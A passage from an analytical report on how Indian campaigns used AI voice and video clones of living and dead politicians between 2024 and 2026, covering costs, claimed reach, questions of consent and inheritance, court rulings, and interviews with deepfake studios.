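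His other figures are harder to reconcile. Jadoun claimed his studio could make 10,000 videos a day, so 1.2 million individual videos would have taken four months. Most of those people must have received a phone call or a video that was not made for them personally. The total is still large for one local politician. Dhanuraj and colleagues put the average parliamentary constituency at 1.5 to 2.5 million eligible voters, so 1.2 million people would be about half to four-fifths of a constituency. They also report that a candidate in a larger state could legally spend $113,154. Rathore, who was not running, spent about a fifth of that on his clone.

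Other companies charged less. Countercurrents' *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (2025) reports that iToConnect charged half a rupee for an AI call, compared with four rupees for a human caller, and placed 25 million AI calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh in the two weeks before the general election there. At those prices, the calls would have cost about $150,000 instead of $1.2 million with human callers.

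Claims about savings vary widely. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, says that AI calls were eight times cheaper than call centers. This is exactly the ratio between iToConnect's two prices, so GNET may be repeating the company's sales pitch. Digital Narratives' *Artificial intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th general elections* reports savings of up to 50 times. Marketplace's *The dark side of AI in India's election* reports that the technology costs a tenth as much as large rallies, but this comparison is not very informative because rallies and phone calls do different things for a campaign. The per-call prices are more useful, and at half a rupee to two rupees, almost any serious candidate could afford them.

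### Other approved clones in the 2024 election

Politicians from several parties used clones of themselves in 2024. In March, Aam Aadmi Party workers used a clone of Kejriwal's voice to release two messages from him while he was in jail. Dhanuraj and colleagues record that the messages carried an AI disclaimer. The words were apparently Kejriwal's own, unlike a chatbot's replies, and only the sound was synthetic. But a jailed politician cannot easily check what colleagues publish in his voice.

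Shashi Tharoor, a prominent Congress politician, interviewed his own AI avatar, according to Shukla. Viewers saw the two together, so they could not have mistaken the avatar for him. Jadoun's studio had cloned Gehlot a few months before it worked with Rathore and with the team of Prem Singh Tamang, chief minister of the Himalayan state of Sikkim. One studio therefore served the BJP, its main national rival and a regional party within six months. Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) also found that parties across the ideological spectrum were approaching Jadoun. In the same campaign, parties cloned dead leaders with other people's permission.

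Press reports often place clones of Modi in the same category, but there is little evidence that he approved them. The New York Times described a WhatsApp clip in which his avatar greeted voters by name. The newspaper could not establish the clip's origin, and Modi appeared to wear two different pairs of glasses in it. The Canadian business channel BNN (2024) showed a similar clip by Jadoun, in which a synthetic Modi addressed four people by name as "my dear". One was named Manoj Bhagat, like the Congress politician who left his voice on file with the studio. If that is the same man, the clip was a demonstration for customers, not canvassing for the BJP.

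Some of these videos were made for party workers, not to persuade voters. Jadoun told Open that the workers liked to receive a personal video from their leader and usually knew it was fabricated. They kept it as a souvenir or showed it to their families. The leader may not have been asked for permission, however.

The calls Wired described, in which Modi's cloned voice endorsed a local candidate, are a more serious case. Modi belonged to the same party and might have been happy to endorse the candidate, but that is only a guess. A candidate who orders a clone of a more famous colleague cannot consent to the impersonation on that colleague's behalf, even if the candidate approved the advertisement.

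### The $50 million estimate

Nearly every account of AI in the 2024 election repeats that parties spent $50 million on it. The figure comes from Rest of World's *AI companies are making millions producing election content in India* (2024), which projected that parties would spend over $50 million on AI-generated campaign material that year. Outlook's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* (2024) credits Rest of World but says that parties "may be spending up to" that amount, which turns a minimum into a maximum. Shukla, writing on May 24 with a week of voting left, used "over" and named no source.

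After the election, some writers reported the projection as actual spending. Shukla and Schneier's essay, which BOOM republished as *India's Use of AI in Elections Offers Insights for Global Democracies*, says that parties "spent an estimated US$50 million on authorized AI-generated content". The word "authorized" is new, and excludes some of what "AI-generated campaign material" could cover. Dhanuraj and colleagues then cited Shukla and Schneier for the same sum but included deepfakes of Bollywood stars who had not agreed to appear. Neither source gave new evidence for its changes. Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, were more careful and kept both "projected" and "reported".

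Countercurrents attributes the $60 million figure to Wired and gives it as the value of India's deepfake industry. An industry can have customers outside politics, and its value is not the same as its sales in one election, so the two numbers do not confirm each other just because they are close.

Prices from the campaign allow a rough check of the $50 million figure. GNET reports more than 50 million AI calls in the two months before voting began in April. At half a rupee to two rupees each, these would have cost between $300,000 and $1.2 million, or at most about 2% of the total. The rest would have had to go to videos, images, songs, software and consultants' fees. A party worker in Bihar later put the price of a one-minute AI video at 2,000 to 3,000 rupees, or roughly $25 to $35. At that price, $50 million would buy well over a million videos.

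That makes the estimate look high. It seems more reasonable when divided among India's 543 parliamentary constituencies, because $50 million is about $92,000 for each, or what four local politicians as keen as Rathore would have spent. But as of May, Digital Narratives had counted only about 40 campaigns that had used generative AI. If that were close to the full number, they would have had to spend an average of over $1 million each.

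The true figure could be several times lower or somewhat higher. The $50 million is not a measured total, nor is it the amount spent on clones that had their subjects' consent. An audit of party accounts would not settle the matter, because it would miss clones like Rathore's, which he paid for himself. The sum is only about 0.3% of the $16 billion that the Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the whole election to cost.

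### Bihar in 2025 and the state elections of 2026

Most of the AI material BOOM found before Bihar's election in late 2025 was not impersonation. The chief minister's party, the Janata Dal (United), used comic-book characters to praise new roads. Congress featured a singing monkey. The BJP trained its volunteers to make images and short videos with free tools, and reminded them about the Information Technology Act to keep them out of trouble.

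Rest of World's *Cheap and powerful AI campaigns target voters in India* reports that voice cloning was nevertheless popular because it could reach remote areas, and that campaign teams used commercial voice generators and chatbots to produce speeches in local dialects. Raj Abhishek's firm, Political Hub, was sending videos to voters' phones in which Modi spoke these dialects. The firm told BOOM that it settled each script in several rounds of discussion with the party. This is closer control over the words than The New York Times described in Rathore's case, but the party again approved them, and BOOM does not say that Modi was involved.

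Abhishek of Political Hub said that the firm's videos had no watermark and that people often could not distinguish them from real speeches, which he called "part of the risk". The firm had hired fact-checkers to verify its claims, but voters cannot tell from an accurate script that Modi never recorded the speech. Another company, Rajyatantra, said that it kept an audit trail of its AI material and disclosed the source on social media.

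Campaign workers collected phone numbers the older way, by giving people calendars or pamphlets with a leader's photograph in exchange. The numbers went into databases for calls and WhatsApp messages. Accepting a calendar is hardly consent to hear from a synthetic version of the prime minister, and Vivek Singh Baghri, whose company Leadtech ran automated surveys in Bihar, admitted that consent was loosely defined.

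The evidence about living leaders is less specific for the state elections of April 2026. Parties in Tamil Nadu used AI platforms to generate material, draft speeches and target voters, and Vijay, the film star whose party won the state, addressed several constituencies at once by hologram. A hologram can project a real performance without any synthetic speech, and Modi had already used holograms at rallies in 2014, long before voice cloning. Outlook's *Manufacturing Reality* lists voice cloning among the techniques that Indian parties have used, and reports experts' concern that AI will favor parties with more money and technology. None of this identifies a particular clone of a living leader in 2026, who approved it or what it told voters. It is reasonable to think the practice continued, but the 2024 election provides much better evidence of how it worked.

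The concern about money also needs qualification, because free tools and calls at two rupees or less mean that even a small party can afford to make a clone. Voter lists and the WhatsApp groups to reach those voters are harder to get, and the BJP has a large advantage in both. In Bihar it had groups for individual polling booths.

### Reach and persuasion

The press has established that politicians from several rival parties ordered clones of themselves. Clients and suppliers said this on the record, and reporters watched some of the work. However, the clients and suppliers were open mainly with journalists. Abhishek told BOOM that his videos had no watermark, so the people who received them were unlikely to find out that they were synthetic.

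Estimates of how many voters these messages reached vary widely. VOA (2024), the US-funded broadcaster, wrote during the general election that AI had helped politicians connect with "tens of thousands of voters". Rathore alone claimed more than ten times that. Nearly all of the larger numbers come from people who made, bought or commissioned the material, and they measure different things.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Problem |
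|---|---|---|
| Tiwari's videos reached about 15 million people | A BJP official, in VICE | This is roughly Delhi's entire electorate |
| Rathore reached 1.2 million people | Rathore, in The New York Times | The total may include people who did not answer |
| iToConnect placed 25 million calls in two weeks | Countercurrents | It counts calls, and one person can receive several |
| Campaigns placed over 50 million calls in two months | GNET | It counts calls, and does not say how many people listened |
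| The Janata Dal (United) reached 70 million users a month | A party consultant, in BOOM | Bihar has about 75 million voters, and the material was memes and cartoons |

The claimed reach of the Tiwari videos is implausible. The BJP sent them to 5,800 WhatsApp groups, which were then limited to 256 members each. Even if every group was full and nobody belonged to more than one, the videos would have gone to fewer than 1.5 million people. Forwarding could have added more, but a tenfold increase in the day before the vote seems unlikely, and nobody outside WhatsApp could have measured it.

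Call totals also overstate how many people listened. Baghri told BOOM that 50 to 60% of the people his company's system called either did not answer or hung up when they realized that the caller was not human. His surveys did not use a familiar politician's voice, which might hold people's attention for longer. If the same proportion applied to the 50 million calls that GNET reports, people would have listened to between 20 and 25 million of them. The number of listeners would be lower still if campaigns called some people more than once.

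Evidence of persuasion is weaker still. Savara told Outlook that personalized calls were making a huge impact. Sasidharan Ayyavu, whose company in Tamil Nadu works on voice cloning, reported impressive results. Abhishek said that dialect videos had created an emotional bond with voters in Jharkhand and that the BJP had gained in the areas concerned. All three sell these services. Abhishek's claim is at least specific enough to test, but campaigns choose where to send their videos and may pick places where they already expect to gain.

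Election results are also weak evidence of whether the cloned messages swayed voters. The BJP won only 8 of Delhi's 70 seats after the Tiwari videos, and Gehlot's party lost Rajasthan after his personalized messages, but both parties might have done worse without them. Waghre doubted in The New York Times that AI content was persuasive enough to affect the 2024 election, though he too had no measurement. A campaign could measure the effect fairly cheaply by not calling a random part of its call list, then comparing turnout and voting intentions between the two groups.

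## Press and court reports: dead leaders whose consent others supplied

When a campaign calls a clone of a dead politician authorized, it means that somebody else approved it, since the politician cannot refuse, as Rathore could have when Jadoun filmed him. Most of the Indian examples come from Tamil Nadu, where the two main parties both trace their origins to C. N. Annadurai. He founded the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK) in 1949, became chief minister in 1967 and died in 1969. M. Karunanidhi, a screenwriter, succeeded him. M. G. Ramachandran, a film star known as MGR, broke with Karunanidhi in 1972 and founded what is now the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK), which his former co-star Jayalalithaa later led. All four leaders are dead, and AI versions of all four have appeared in political material since 2023.

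### Karunanidhi at his son's events

Karunanidhi died in 2018. His likeness first reappeared at his centenary celebrations in September 2023, according to The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father's deepfake campaigning for him*. Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the likeness addressed the DMK youth wing's conference in Salem, where it accused Modi's government of "robbing the state" of its share of funds and drew much applause. Soon afterwards it congratulated T. R. Baalu, a party veteran, on his autobiography. Muonium, the company that gave Shukla a sample of Modi's dubbed radio program, made the Baalu video.

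The DMK's 75th anniversary celebration, in September 2024, was more elaborate. The party left an empty chair beside M. K. Stalin, Karunanidhi's son and then chief minister, while a screen showed Karunanidhi sitting next to him. The one-minute speech, in a synthetic voice, expressed pride in Stalin and called him "India's role-model Chief Minister". Party workers cheered, according to The Hindu's *Augmented reality, AI bring late Karunanidhi alive on stage*. South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025) credits Muonium with this video too.

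The party clearly approved of the clip, since its leader, Stalin, was sitting beside the empty chair. Stalin was also Karunanidhi's son, so at least one heir approved. But Karunanidhi had other children, including an older son, M. K. Alagiri, who fought Stalin for the succession until the DMK expelled him in 2014. Alagiri may not have wanted his father's voice used to settle that dispute.

People in the hall knew that Karunanidhi was dead and that they were watching a recreation, but television viewers had less context. Several Tamil news channels carried the Baalu video live, and Frieda Devadasan, a 56-year-old housekeeper in Chennai, assumed that they were replaying an old recording. She learned days later that it was computer-generated, and told her interviewer so with more delight than embarrassment. Viewers who know that a politician is dead can still believe that he once said the words,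 though studios tend to assume that his death is disclosure enough.

### Jayalalithaa and the succession she left open

The AIADMK released its clip of Jayalalithaa on February 24, 2024, which would have been her 76th birthday. Senior leaders paid their respects at party headquarters and then played the recording. India TV (2024) quotes its opening, in which the voice introduces itself as Jayalalithaa and thanks "this technology, which gave me a chance to speak to you". This is a kind of disclosure, but it is made in the dead leader's simulated voice. The voice also called the DMK government "corrupt and useless", according to The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024), and asked the public to support Edappadi K. Palaniswami, the party's leader, according to Deccan Herald (2024).

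Jayalalithaa's party approved the clip, but she had never said that she wanted Palaniswami to lead the party. She twice chose another colleague, O. Panneerselvam, to stand in as chief minister when court cases forced her out of office. Palaniswami got the job only after her death, with the support of her close aide V. Sasikala, and later broke with Sasikala. The AIADMK expelled Panneerselvam in 2022, and he ran against its candidate in the general election for which it had made the clip. According to South First, many still see Sasikala as Jayalalithaa's true heir, and Palaniswami needs Jayalalithaa's voice to unify a party he already controls. If that is right, the clip was useful to him because she had left open who should lead the party after her.

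### Fathers, a singer and an ailing leader

H. Vasanthakumar represented the southern constituency of Kanniyakumari for Congress until he died of Covid-19 in August 2020. His son Vijay Vasanth won the seat in the by-election that followed. Four days before voting began in 2024, an AI video of the father appeared on Instagram. In it he says he has "departed physically" but remains with the people emotionally, and calls his son the heir who will finish his work.

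The Quint's *This Video of H Vasanthakumar Campaiging For His Son is a Deepfake* ran the clip through two detection tools, and both correctly classed it as AI-generated. The son's spokesperson had provided more useful information by telling Reuters that the campaign made the video itself. The son, Vijay Vasanth, had already won the seat by more than 137,000 votes without such a video, so winning it again would be little evidence of the video's effect.

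Jadoun's studio made a video in which Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, a former chief minister of Andhra Pradesh who died in 2009, endorsed his son Jagan, then the state's chief minister. According to Outlook, nobody posted it officially, but it spread widely on WhatsApp. It is unclear who ordered it. Even if Jagan did, a son's approval looks less conclusive here, because his sister Y. S. Sharmila was leading the state's Congress party against him in that election. Each could have claimed to speak for their father, and they would have given opposite answers.

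Mahendra Kapoor, who died in 2008, was a Hindi film singer famous for patriotic songs, not a politician. Index on Censorship reports that the BJP used a synthetic version of his voice in a montage of Modi's achievements on its verified Instagram account. The party evidently approved its own post, but it is not known who made the voice or whether Kapoor's family agreed. The film industry offered a higher standard. In January 2024 the composer A. R. Rahman, who had recreated the voices of two dead singers for a Tamil film, said he had asked their families for permission and paid them.

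In neighboring Kerala, an Instagram story used the voice of E. K. Nayanar, a Communist chief minister who died in 2004, to support a candidate in the Attingal constituency. His party's West Bengal branch released an AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a leader who was still alive. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* notes that he was 80 and too ill to appear in public. He died that August. He may well have approved the words, but voters had only the party's assurance that he had.

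### Annadurai endorses a party he never knew

The recreation of Annadurai drew the loudest objections. Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), the party film star Vijay founded in 2024, released it in September 2025, seven months before the state election. News Arena India (2025) covered the dispute on September 17. NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'* and The Federal's *Vijay's TVK releases AI-generated video targeting DMK, Stalin* attribute the clip to the party, which means TVK approved it. Neither outlet identifies the studio or mentions any relative's agreement.

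In the two-and-a-half-minute clip, Annadurai tells Vijay that the young people who brought him to power in 1967 now stand behind Vijay. He attacks the sale of liquor, accuses those who ruled in his name of working for "their sons' upliftment", and hopes that TVK will win, which would remove the DMK, the party he founded, from power.

A. Saravanan, a spokesperson for the DMK, called the video "a cheap tactic for political gain" and said using AI for social good was fine but misusing it for politics was not. By that standard, the DMK should not have made Karunanidhi attack Modi's government or praise Stalin. Within two days the party had published its own AI video. According to NDTV's *Tamil Nadu Polls Turn Theatrical*, it showed Periyar, a social reformer who died in 1973 and whom both parties claim as an inspiration. The Federal's *AI-driven political campaigns heat up Tamil Nadu 2026 election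 battle* describes the video as Stalin's voice explaining Periyar's ideals. September 17 is Periyar's birthday, so the DMK may have planned a video before TVK released anything.

### Who approved, and who else might have

In each case where the approver is known, the approver also benefited.

| Person recreated | Who approved | Who benefited | Who else could claim to speak for them |
|---|---|---|---|
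| Karunanidhi | The DMK, under his son Stalin | Stalin and the DMK | His other children, including Alagiri |
| Jayalalithaa | The AIADMK, under Palaniswami | Palaniswami | Her niece and nephew; Sasikala |
| Vasanthakumar | His son's campaign | His son | Other relatives |
| Reddy | Unknown | His son Jagan | His daughter Sharmila |
| Kapoor | The BJP, for the post; otherwise unknown | The BJP | His family |
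| Annadurai | TVK | Vijay | His family; the DMK, which he founded; the AIADMK, which carries his name |

A dead leader's party could decide whether to allow a clip, since it helped shape the leader's public positions. This rule would permit the clips of Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa and forbid TVK's. But parties split, and the winning faction would then control what the synthetic leader says about the split. The rule is also hard to apply to Annadurai, because the AIADMK has carried his name in its own for half a century and could plausibly claim a say in how his likeness is used.

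Relatives are a better choice for private matters because they knew the person and a cruel clip hurts them. But their knowledge of a parent's politics may be less reliable, and they may be politicians themselves. Deepa Jayakumar, Jayalalithaa's niece, started her own political organization a few months after her aunt's death, so asking the family instead of the party would not have produced a neutral answer.

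A third option is to bar anyone from authorizing a new political statement by a dead person unless that person left instructions. None of the politicians above is known to have done so, and most died before voice cloning was realistic. The rule would therefore end the practice for them, but living politicians could still license their voices in a will.

### What the courts have said about rights after death

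Indian courts have mostly refused to let families control a dead person's image. Deepa Jayakumar asked the Madras High Court, the highest court in Tamil Nadu, to stop *Thalaivi* and other screen versions of the life of her aunt, Jayalalithaa. She argued, among other things, that they would invade her aunt's privacy. A single judge ruled against her in 2019, and two judges dismissed her appeal in April 2021. They held that privacy, reputation and personality rights end when a person dies, and that heirs cannot inherit a reputation the way they inherit land or belongings. The same court had recognized Deepa and her brother as heirs to Jayalalithaa's estate a year earlier, so her status as an heir was not in doubt.

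The Delhi High Court reached the same conclusion about Sushant Singh Rajput, a film star who died in 2020. His father, Krishna Kishore Singh, sued over *Nyay: The Justice*, a film that drew on his son's life and death. In July 2023 Justice C. Hari Shankar refused to block the film, holding that Rajput's rights to privacy, publicity and personality had died with him and that his father could not assert them. The judge also found that the filmmakers did not need the family's consent to use the information they had relied on, because it was already in the public domain.

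If read literally, these rulings mean that "authorized" has no legal meaning once the person is dead. An heir who cannot stop a film about a relative also has no personality right to license to a studio. On that reading, Vijay Vasanth's approval of the video of his father was a courtesy, and TVK needed nobody's permission to use Annadurai's likeness.

These rulings may not apply so broadly. Both courts were deciding whether to block a film, not giving final judgment after a trial, and a High Court's view does not bind the High Courts of other states. More importantly, both cases involved actors. Viewers of *Thalaivi* see a performer play Jayalalithaa in scenes that retell her life, and the judges had good reason to protect that kind of storytelling. Neither court was asked about a synthetic voice that sounds like the real woman and endorses a candidate she never endorsed. A court could hold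 that personality rights end at death and still object to such a clip because it deceives voters. Mirza Faizan Asad, a lawyer quoted by South First, thinks deceptive endorsements could amount to misrepresentation or election malpractice but calls the law "a very grey area".

Under Indian law, a statement about a dead person can be criminal defamation only if it would have harmed that person's reputation in life and the speaker means to hurt the feelings of close relatives. This protects the living family, and it applies much more readily to insults than to endorsements. Vasanthakumar's family, for example, could hardly use it to complain about a deepfake in which he praised his son.

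Police opened such a case in the same week as the Annadurai dispute. On September 10, 2025, the Congress Party's unit in Bihar posted a 36-second AI video in which Modi dreams that his late mother criticizes his politics. A BJP official in Delhi complained, and three days later the city's police registered an FIR, the document that opens a criminal case. BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother* lists forgery, defamation and intentional insult among the charges. The Tribune's *Congress defends AI video of PM Modi's late mother amid BJP backlash* calls the clip satirical and reports that Congress defended it. The FIR does not establish that anyone broke the law, but it shows that police can open a case even when the person depicted is dead.

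### An old tradition or an invented opinion

Makers of these videos say the practice is familiar. Tamil parties have long put dead leaders on their posters and hired MGR lookalikes to entertain crowds at rallies. A 28-year-old AI strategist in Bengaluru, whom South First calls Shantanu, says speakers used to tell a crowd what an old leader would have wanted and can now show a video of the leader saying it. Shantanu adds that nobody is trying to convince the public that the leader has come back to life. New Lines Magazine reports that Jadoun also counts depictions of dead leaders among his studio's "ethical" work. *Dead Politicians Hit The Campaign Trail For India's Billion-Voter Election*, on the commentary site Techdirt, likewise describes this kind of deepfake as relatively benign.

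The timing supports them to some extent, because the clips came out around dates when the parties would have been honoring the same people anyway. The AIADMK played Jayalalithaa's voice on her birthday, the DMK showed Karunanidhi seated beside his son on the party's anniversary, and TVK released its video in the week of Annadurai's birthday.

But a poster doesn't express an opinion about this year's candidates, and a lookalike is visibly someone else. Shantanu's own comparison helps him less than he thinks. When Palaniswami says that Jayalalithaa would have wanted people to support him, voters can see who is making the claim and what he stands to gain, but a message in her voice hides both. Sandeep Shastri, a political scientist, told South First that parties go beyond enhancing old recordings by deciding on a message and then manufacturing "emotional legitimacy via a synthetic voice or image".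 He expects this mostly to make existing supporters more loyal, and to work less well on voters under 30.

Some sentences in a clip have more basis in the leader's known views than others. Annadurai opposed the imposition of Hindi, and alcohol was already illegal in the state when he took office. A clip that repeated those views would be close to what Shantanu describes. But Annadurai died five years before Vijay was born and eleven years before the BJP existed, yet in the video he endorses Vijay and thanks him for exposing a secret understanding between the DMK and the central government, which the DMK denies having. We can't infer what he would have thought about that from any speech or letter from the 1960s. Karunanidhi's praise for Stalin has a better basis, because he promoted Stalin within the party, though he died before Stalin became chief minister. Jayalalithaa's support for Palaniswami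 has hardly any basis.

De Ruiter's test, which is whether people would have been willing to appear as a clip portrays them, therefore gives an answer for some sentences but not others. This makes it hard to classify a whole video as authorized or unauthorized.

### Why these cases blur the line

A living politician who has been cloned can usually settle the question of consent by denying it. Even Tiwari, whose consent remains unclear, could explain what he agreed to. A dead leader can't do either, so two sides may agree on who made a clip and who approved it but disagree about whether that approval counted. No clip in the table above is known to have been accepted by everyone with a claim to speak for the dead person.

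The parties' complaints do little to clarify the rule. Saravanan objected to TVK's video as a deepfake, but his party had made its own deepfakes of a dead leader, and he did not distinguish the two by consent. The visible difference was that one helped the DMK and the other hurt it. This is some evidence that Tamil parties treat a dead leader as property to defend against rivals, and much weaker evidence that they share a norm against putting words in people's mouths. It also shows that a party can use deepfakes freely and still condemn rivals for using them, though perhaps less convincingly.

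The disputes continued after TVK won the state. In June 2026 the Communist Party of India's leader in Tamil Nadu condemned obscene AI images of Karunanidhi and Vijay, according to the Tamil newspaper Maalai Malar (2026). ThePrint's *Tamil Nadu Crime Branch-CID registers case over AI deepfake videos* (2026) reports that by September the police were investigating fraudsters who had used deepfakes of Vijay to ask the public for money. The following month an AI video of unknown origin showed MGR in conversation with Vijay. R. B. Udhayakumar, a former AIADMK minister, protested, asking what MGR had to do with Vijay, and another Tamil newspaper, Dinamani (2026), used his question as its headline. An AIADMK politician could make the same objection to a poster showing the two men together.

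## Interviews: why campaigns and studios used cloning, and what they refused

Interviews are almost the only evidence that studios turn down jobs, because a rejected job leaves no clip for a journalist to find. But interviewees often have reputations to protect. The most systematic interviews are the ones behind Daepp and colleagues' four-way classification of AI portrayals.

### Who took part in the main study

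Daepp and colleagues held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, and recorded 64 hours of conversation. They visited Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between June 3 and June 21, 2024, just after India finished voting. In Taiwan they spoke only to people who track or combat manipulation, such as fact-checkers and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants, influencers and founders of AI companies. The study's findings about these creators therefore come from only some of the 37 Indian participants.

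To find interviewees, the team started with its own contacts and asked them to suggest others. The lead researcher, who works at Microsoft Research, read a fifth of the interviews (seven from India and four from Taiwan) and drew up more than 100 codes, or labels for recurring points. She grouped these into five themes and then coded every interview herself. Using one coder kept the coding consistent, but there is no way to know how often another reader would have disagreed. She is neither Indian nor Taiwanese, so she asked colleagues from both places to comment on her analysis.

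Indian participants received between $100 and $400, based on what digital consultants normally charge, while those in Taiwan were unpaid. Payment did not depend on what anyone said. A bigger problem than the payments is that participants could choose to be named and could review their quotations before publication, so the interview was also publicity for a studio founder who chose to be named.

### Persuasion and obvious AI

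The study's main finding about motive is that Indian makers wanted to persuade people and often did not need to deceive them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so viewers would know it came from AI. He said people who understood the message did not care whether the image was real. Nilesh Christopher, the reporter who broke the Tiwari story, told the researchers that politicians were using deepfakes only to reach voters and make memes.

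Making it obvious that content was AI-generated also protected Indian creators, who worried about defamation charges and their reputations. It is harder to accuse someone of lying when a scene is plainly invented.

This explanation works better for cartoons than for clones. A cartoon works just as well when viewers recognize it as AI, but a call that greets a voter by name is appealing partly because the politician seems to have made it. Daepp and colleagues classify approved dubbing as a use that hides AI. Campaigns also did not generally make their use of AI obvious, since The Quint traced at least 19 unlabeled AI visuals during the state campaigns of early 2026.

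The finding also depends on what counts as deception. One influencer told the researchers that ChatGPT helped vary the captions on coordinated posts so that fact-checkers would not notice that someone had paid for them. Even if each caption expressed an opinion that some voters held, readers would be wrong about who was speaking and how many people agreed, much as Bhati was wrong about who had called him. Makers can sincerely say that they do not deceive anyone if they only mean that their political message is true.

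### Law, reputation and plausibility

Daepp and colleagues argue that legal fears, reputational concerns and social context held back deceptive attacks on politicians. Only some of these constraints are evidence of stigma.

One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and several founders of AI startups said they had turned down "unethical" requests because of the legal risk. But people can obey a law without thinking that anyone would condemn them for breaking it. If fear of the law was the main restraint, impersonation could spread quickly once makers noticed that the police rarely acted.

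Reputation is closer to what Bicchieri means by a norm, because other people impose the penalty. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a social media marketing firm, said the industry was so small that he would stop getting work if people found him doing something shady. He was talking about his Instagram page and shady work in general, though, not cloned politicians. A consultant whose clients want attack material might also gain business from a reputation for supplying it.

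The researchers use "social context" to mean that a fake has to fit what people already know. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, rejected a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party because a real endorsement would have made news around the world. Fakes that don't fit would be unconvincing even in a country where nobody disapproved of fakes.

All three restrain anonymous operators less than they restrain people with reputations to protect. Troll groups can delete their old posts and start again under new names, and campaigns can pay them to spread material. One interviewee hired a network of accounts to post supportive comments, then discovered that they had previously posted for the party she opposed.

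Indian fact-checkers told the researchers that they saw less use of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, after it introduced a fee of $1 a month. They thought this was because the fee tied users to identifiable payment accounts. Nobody tested this explanation, and some users may have moved to free services, but a dollar is too little to deter a political campaign. If the fact-checkers are right, people stopped because they did not want to be identified, which suggests that they expected condemnation or punishment.

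### What Jadoun did after the Mandanna video

The best individual evidence of stigma comes from Jadoun, who later cloned Rathore. In November 2023, a deepfake that put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body caused a national scandal. Jadoun told Daepp and colleagues that the coverage gave deepfakes such a bad name that he stopped making them and thought his business was over. He did not want the political clients who were starting to approach him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?* also described him as reluctant.

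The erosion argument predicts the opposite. The Mandanna video, made without its subject's consent, damaged the reputation of Jadoun, who mostly did effects for films and advertisements. At least in late 2023, he did not expect the public to distinguish his work from that video.

The stigma kept Jadoun out of politics only briefly. Open called the interruption "momentary", and around the state election that same month, Gehlot's team was greeting voters with a clone from Jadoun's company. Jadoun told Open that he made political deepfakes only for party workers, never for voters. The Gehlot messages were already an exception, and by April he was building Rathore's avatar for use on voters. The lasting change was his decision to add a visible watermark to his work.

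### The jobs he turned down

Jadoun said that hundreds of politicians approached him during the 2024 election and that more than half wanted something "unethical", according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal (2024). Some asked for fake audio of rivals making gaffes, or for rivals' faces on pornographic images. In *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election* (Zaffar and Abdulla, 2024), he similarly said that his company refused half its assignments. Both figures are his own estimates. He told Index on Censorship that parties sent PR agencies and consultants instead of approaching him directly, which would let a politician deny having asked.

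Other clients wanted to be able to dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Some campaigns asked for poor-quality fakes of their own candidate, which they could release if a damaging genuine video came out. One politician expected a rival to leak a sex video of him and asked Jadoun for a copy with another man's face, so that he could call the original a fake.

A deliberately bad fake of one's own candidate is also an authorized deepfake, but it harms voters and whoever made the genuine recording. Jadoun's objection to this job must therefore have been that it deceived the audience, not that it used someone's face without permission.

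Jadoun did not apply either principle strictly. His studio made the video of Reddy endorsing Jagan and the one of Modi greeting people by name, and there is no good evidence that Modi agreed to appear. According to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, Rathore's avatar was meant to convince 300,000 potential voters that they had talked to him personally. Jadoun's rules seem to have protected rival candidates better than they protected the people receiving his messages.

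The same report says that he had delivered five AI campaigns for a total of $55,000. If hundreds of politicians asked and nearly half wanted acceptable work, his ethical objections can't be the main reason so few became clients. Many were probably just inquiring. The share of requests he refused is therefore better evidence of what politicians felt free to ask for than of how much income he gave up.

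Jadoun told Rebelo (2024) that he quit political projects after the second of the election's seven phases because of what parties were requesting. Quitting then is better evidence of conviction than anything he said about his ethics, because most of the country had yet to vote and he stood to lose business. However, his home state of Rajasthan finished voting in the second phase, so some of that business would have ended anyway.

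### Three firms sign a pledge, and no party does

Jadoun, Nayagam of Muonium and a third company, Dubverse, published an "Ethical A.I. coalition manifesto". According to Shukla, they promised to protect data privacy, uphold election integrity and prevent the creation or spread of harmful content. Digital Narratives connects the manifesto with the government's AI advisory of March 2024, so the signatories may have been responding to regulators as much as to public disgust over the Mandanna video.

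The promise leaves each firm to decide what is harmful. Nayagam had already recreated Karunanidhi and cloned the voice of the singer S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, who died in 2020, for a film song. Shukla reports a legal dispute over that use of his voice. Nayagam told South First a year later that he would never want to harm a community or spread "blatantly false data". A synthetic endorsement by a dead leader can easily pass that test, because the leader's opinion may be the only false thing in it.

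In February 2024, 15 organizations and more than 200 individuals signed an open letter asking political parties to renounce deceptive synthetic media, and Waghre reports that no party publicly did so. As Zaffar and Abdulla quote it, the letter asked candidates not to use deepfakes "to create deceptive or misleading synthetic content", so a party could have signed it and kept releasing labeled dubs of its leader's speeches in a cloned voice. In April, according to Newslaundry's *Surrogate ads, voter surveillance, hate speech online* (2024), civil society groups told the Election Commission that parties should commit not to use deepfake technology, without limiting this to deceptive uses. Parties that were already cloning their own leaders had an obvious reason to reject that broader commitment.

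Their silence in February is harder to interpret. Parties ignore many letters from campaign groups, and a party might have worried that signing alone would restrict it but not its rivals, as Bicchieri's model would predict. Still, signing would have had no immediate downside. The fact that no party signed suggests that they did not expect voters to reward them for making the promise or punish them for not making it.

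### What consultants said anonymously

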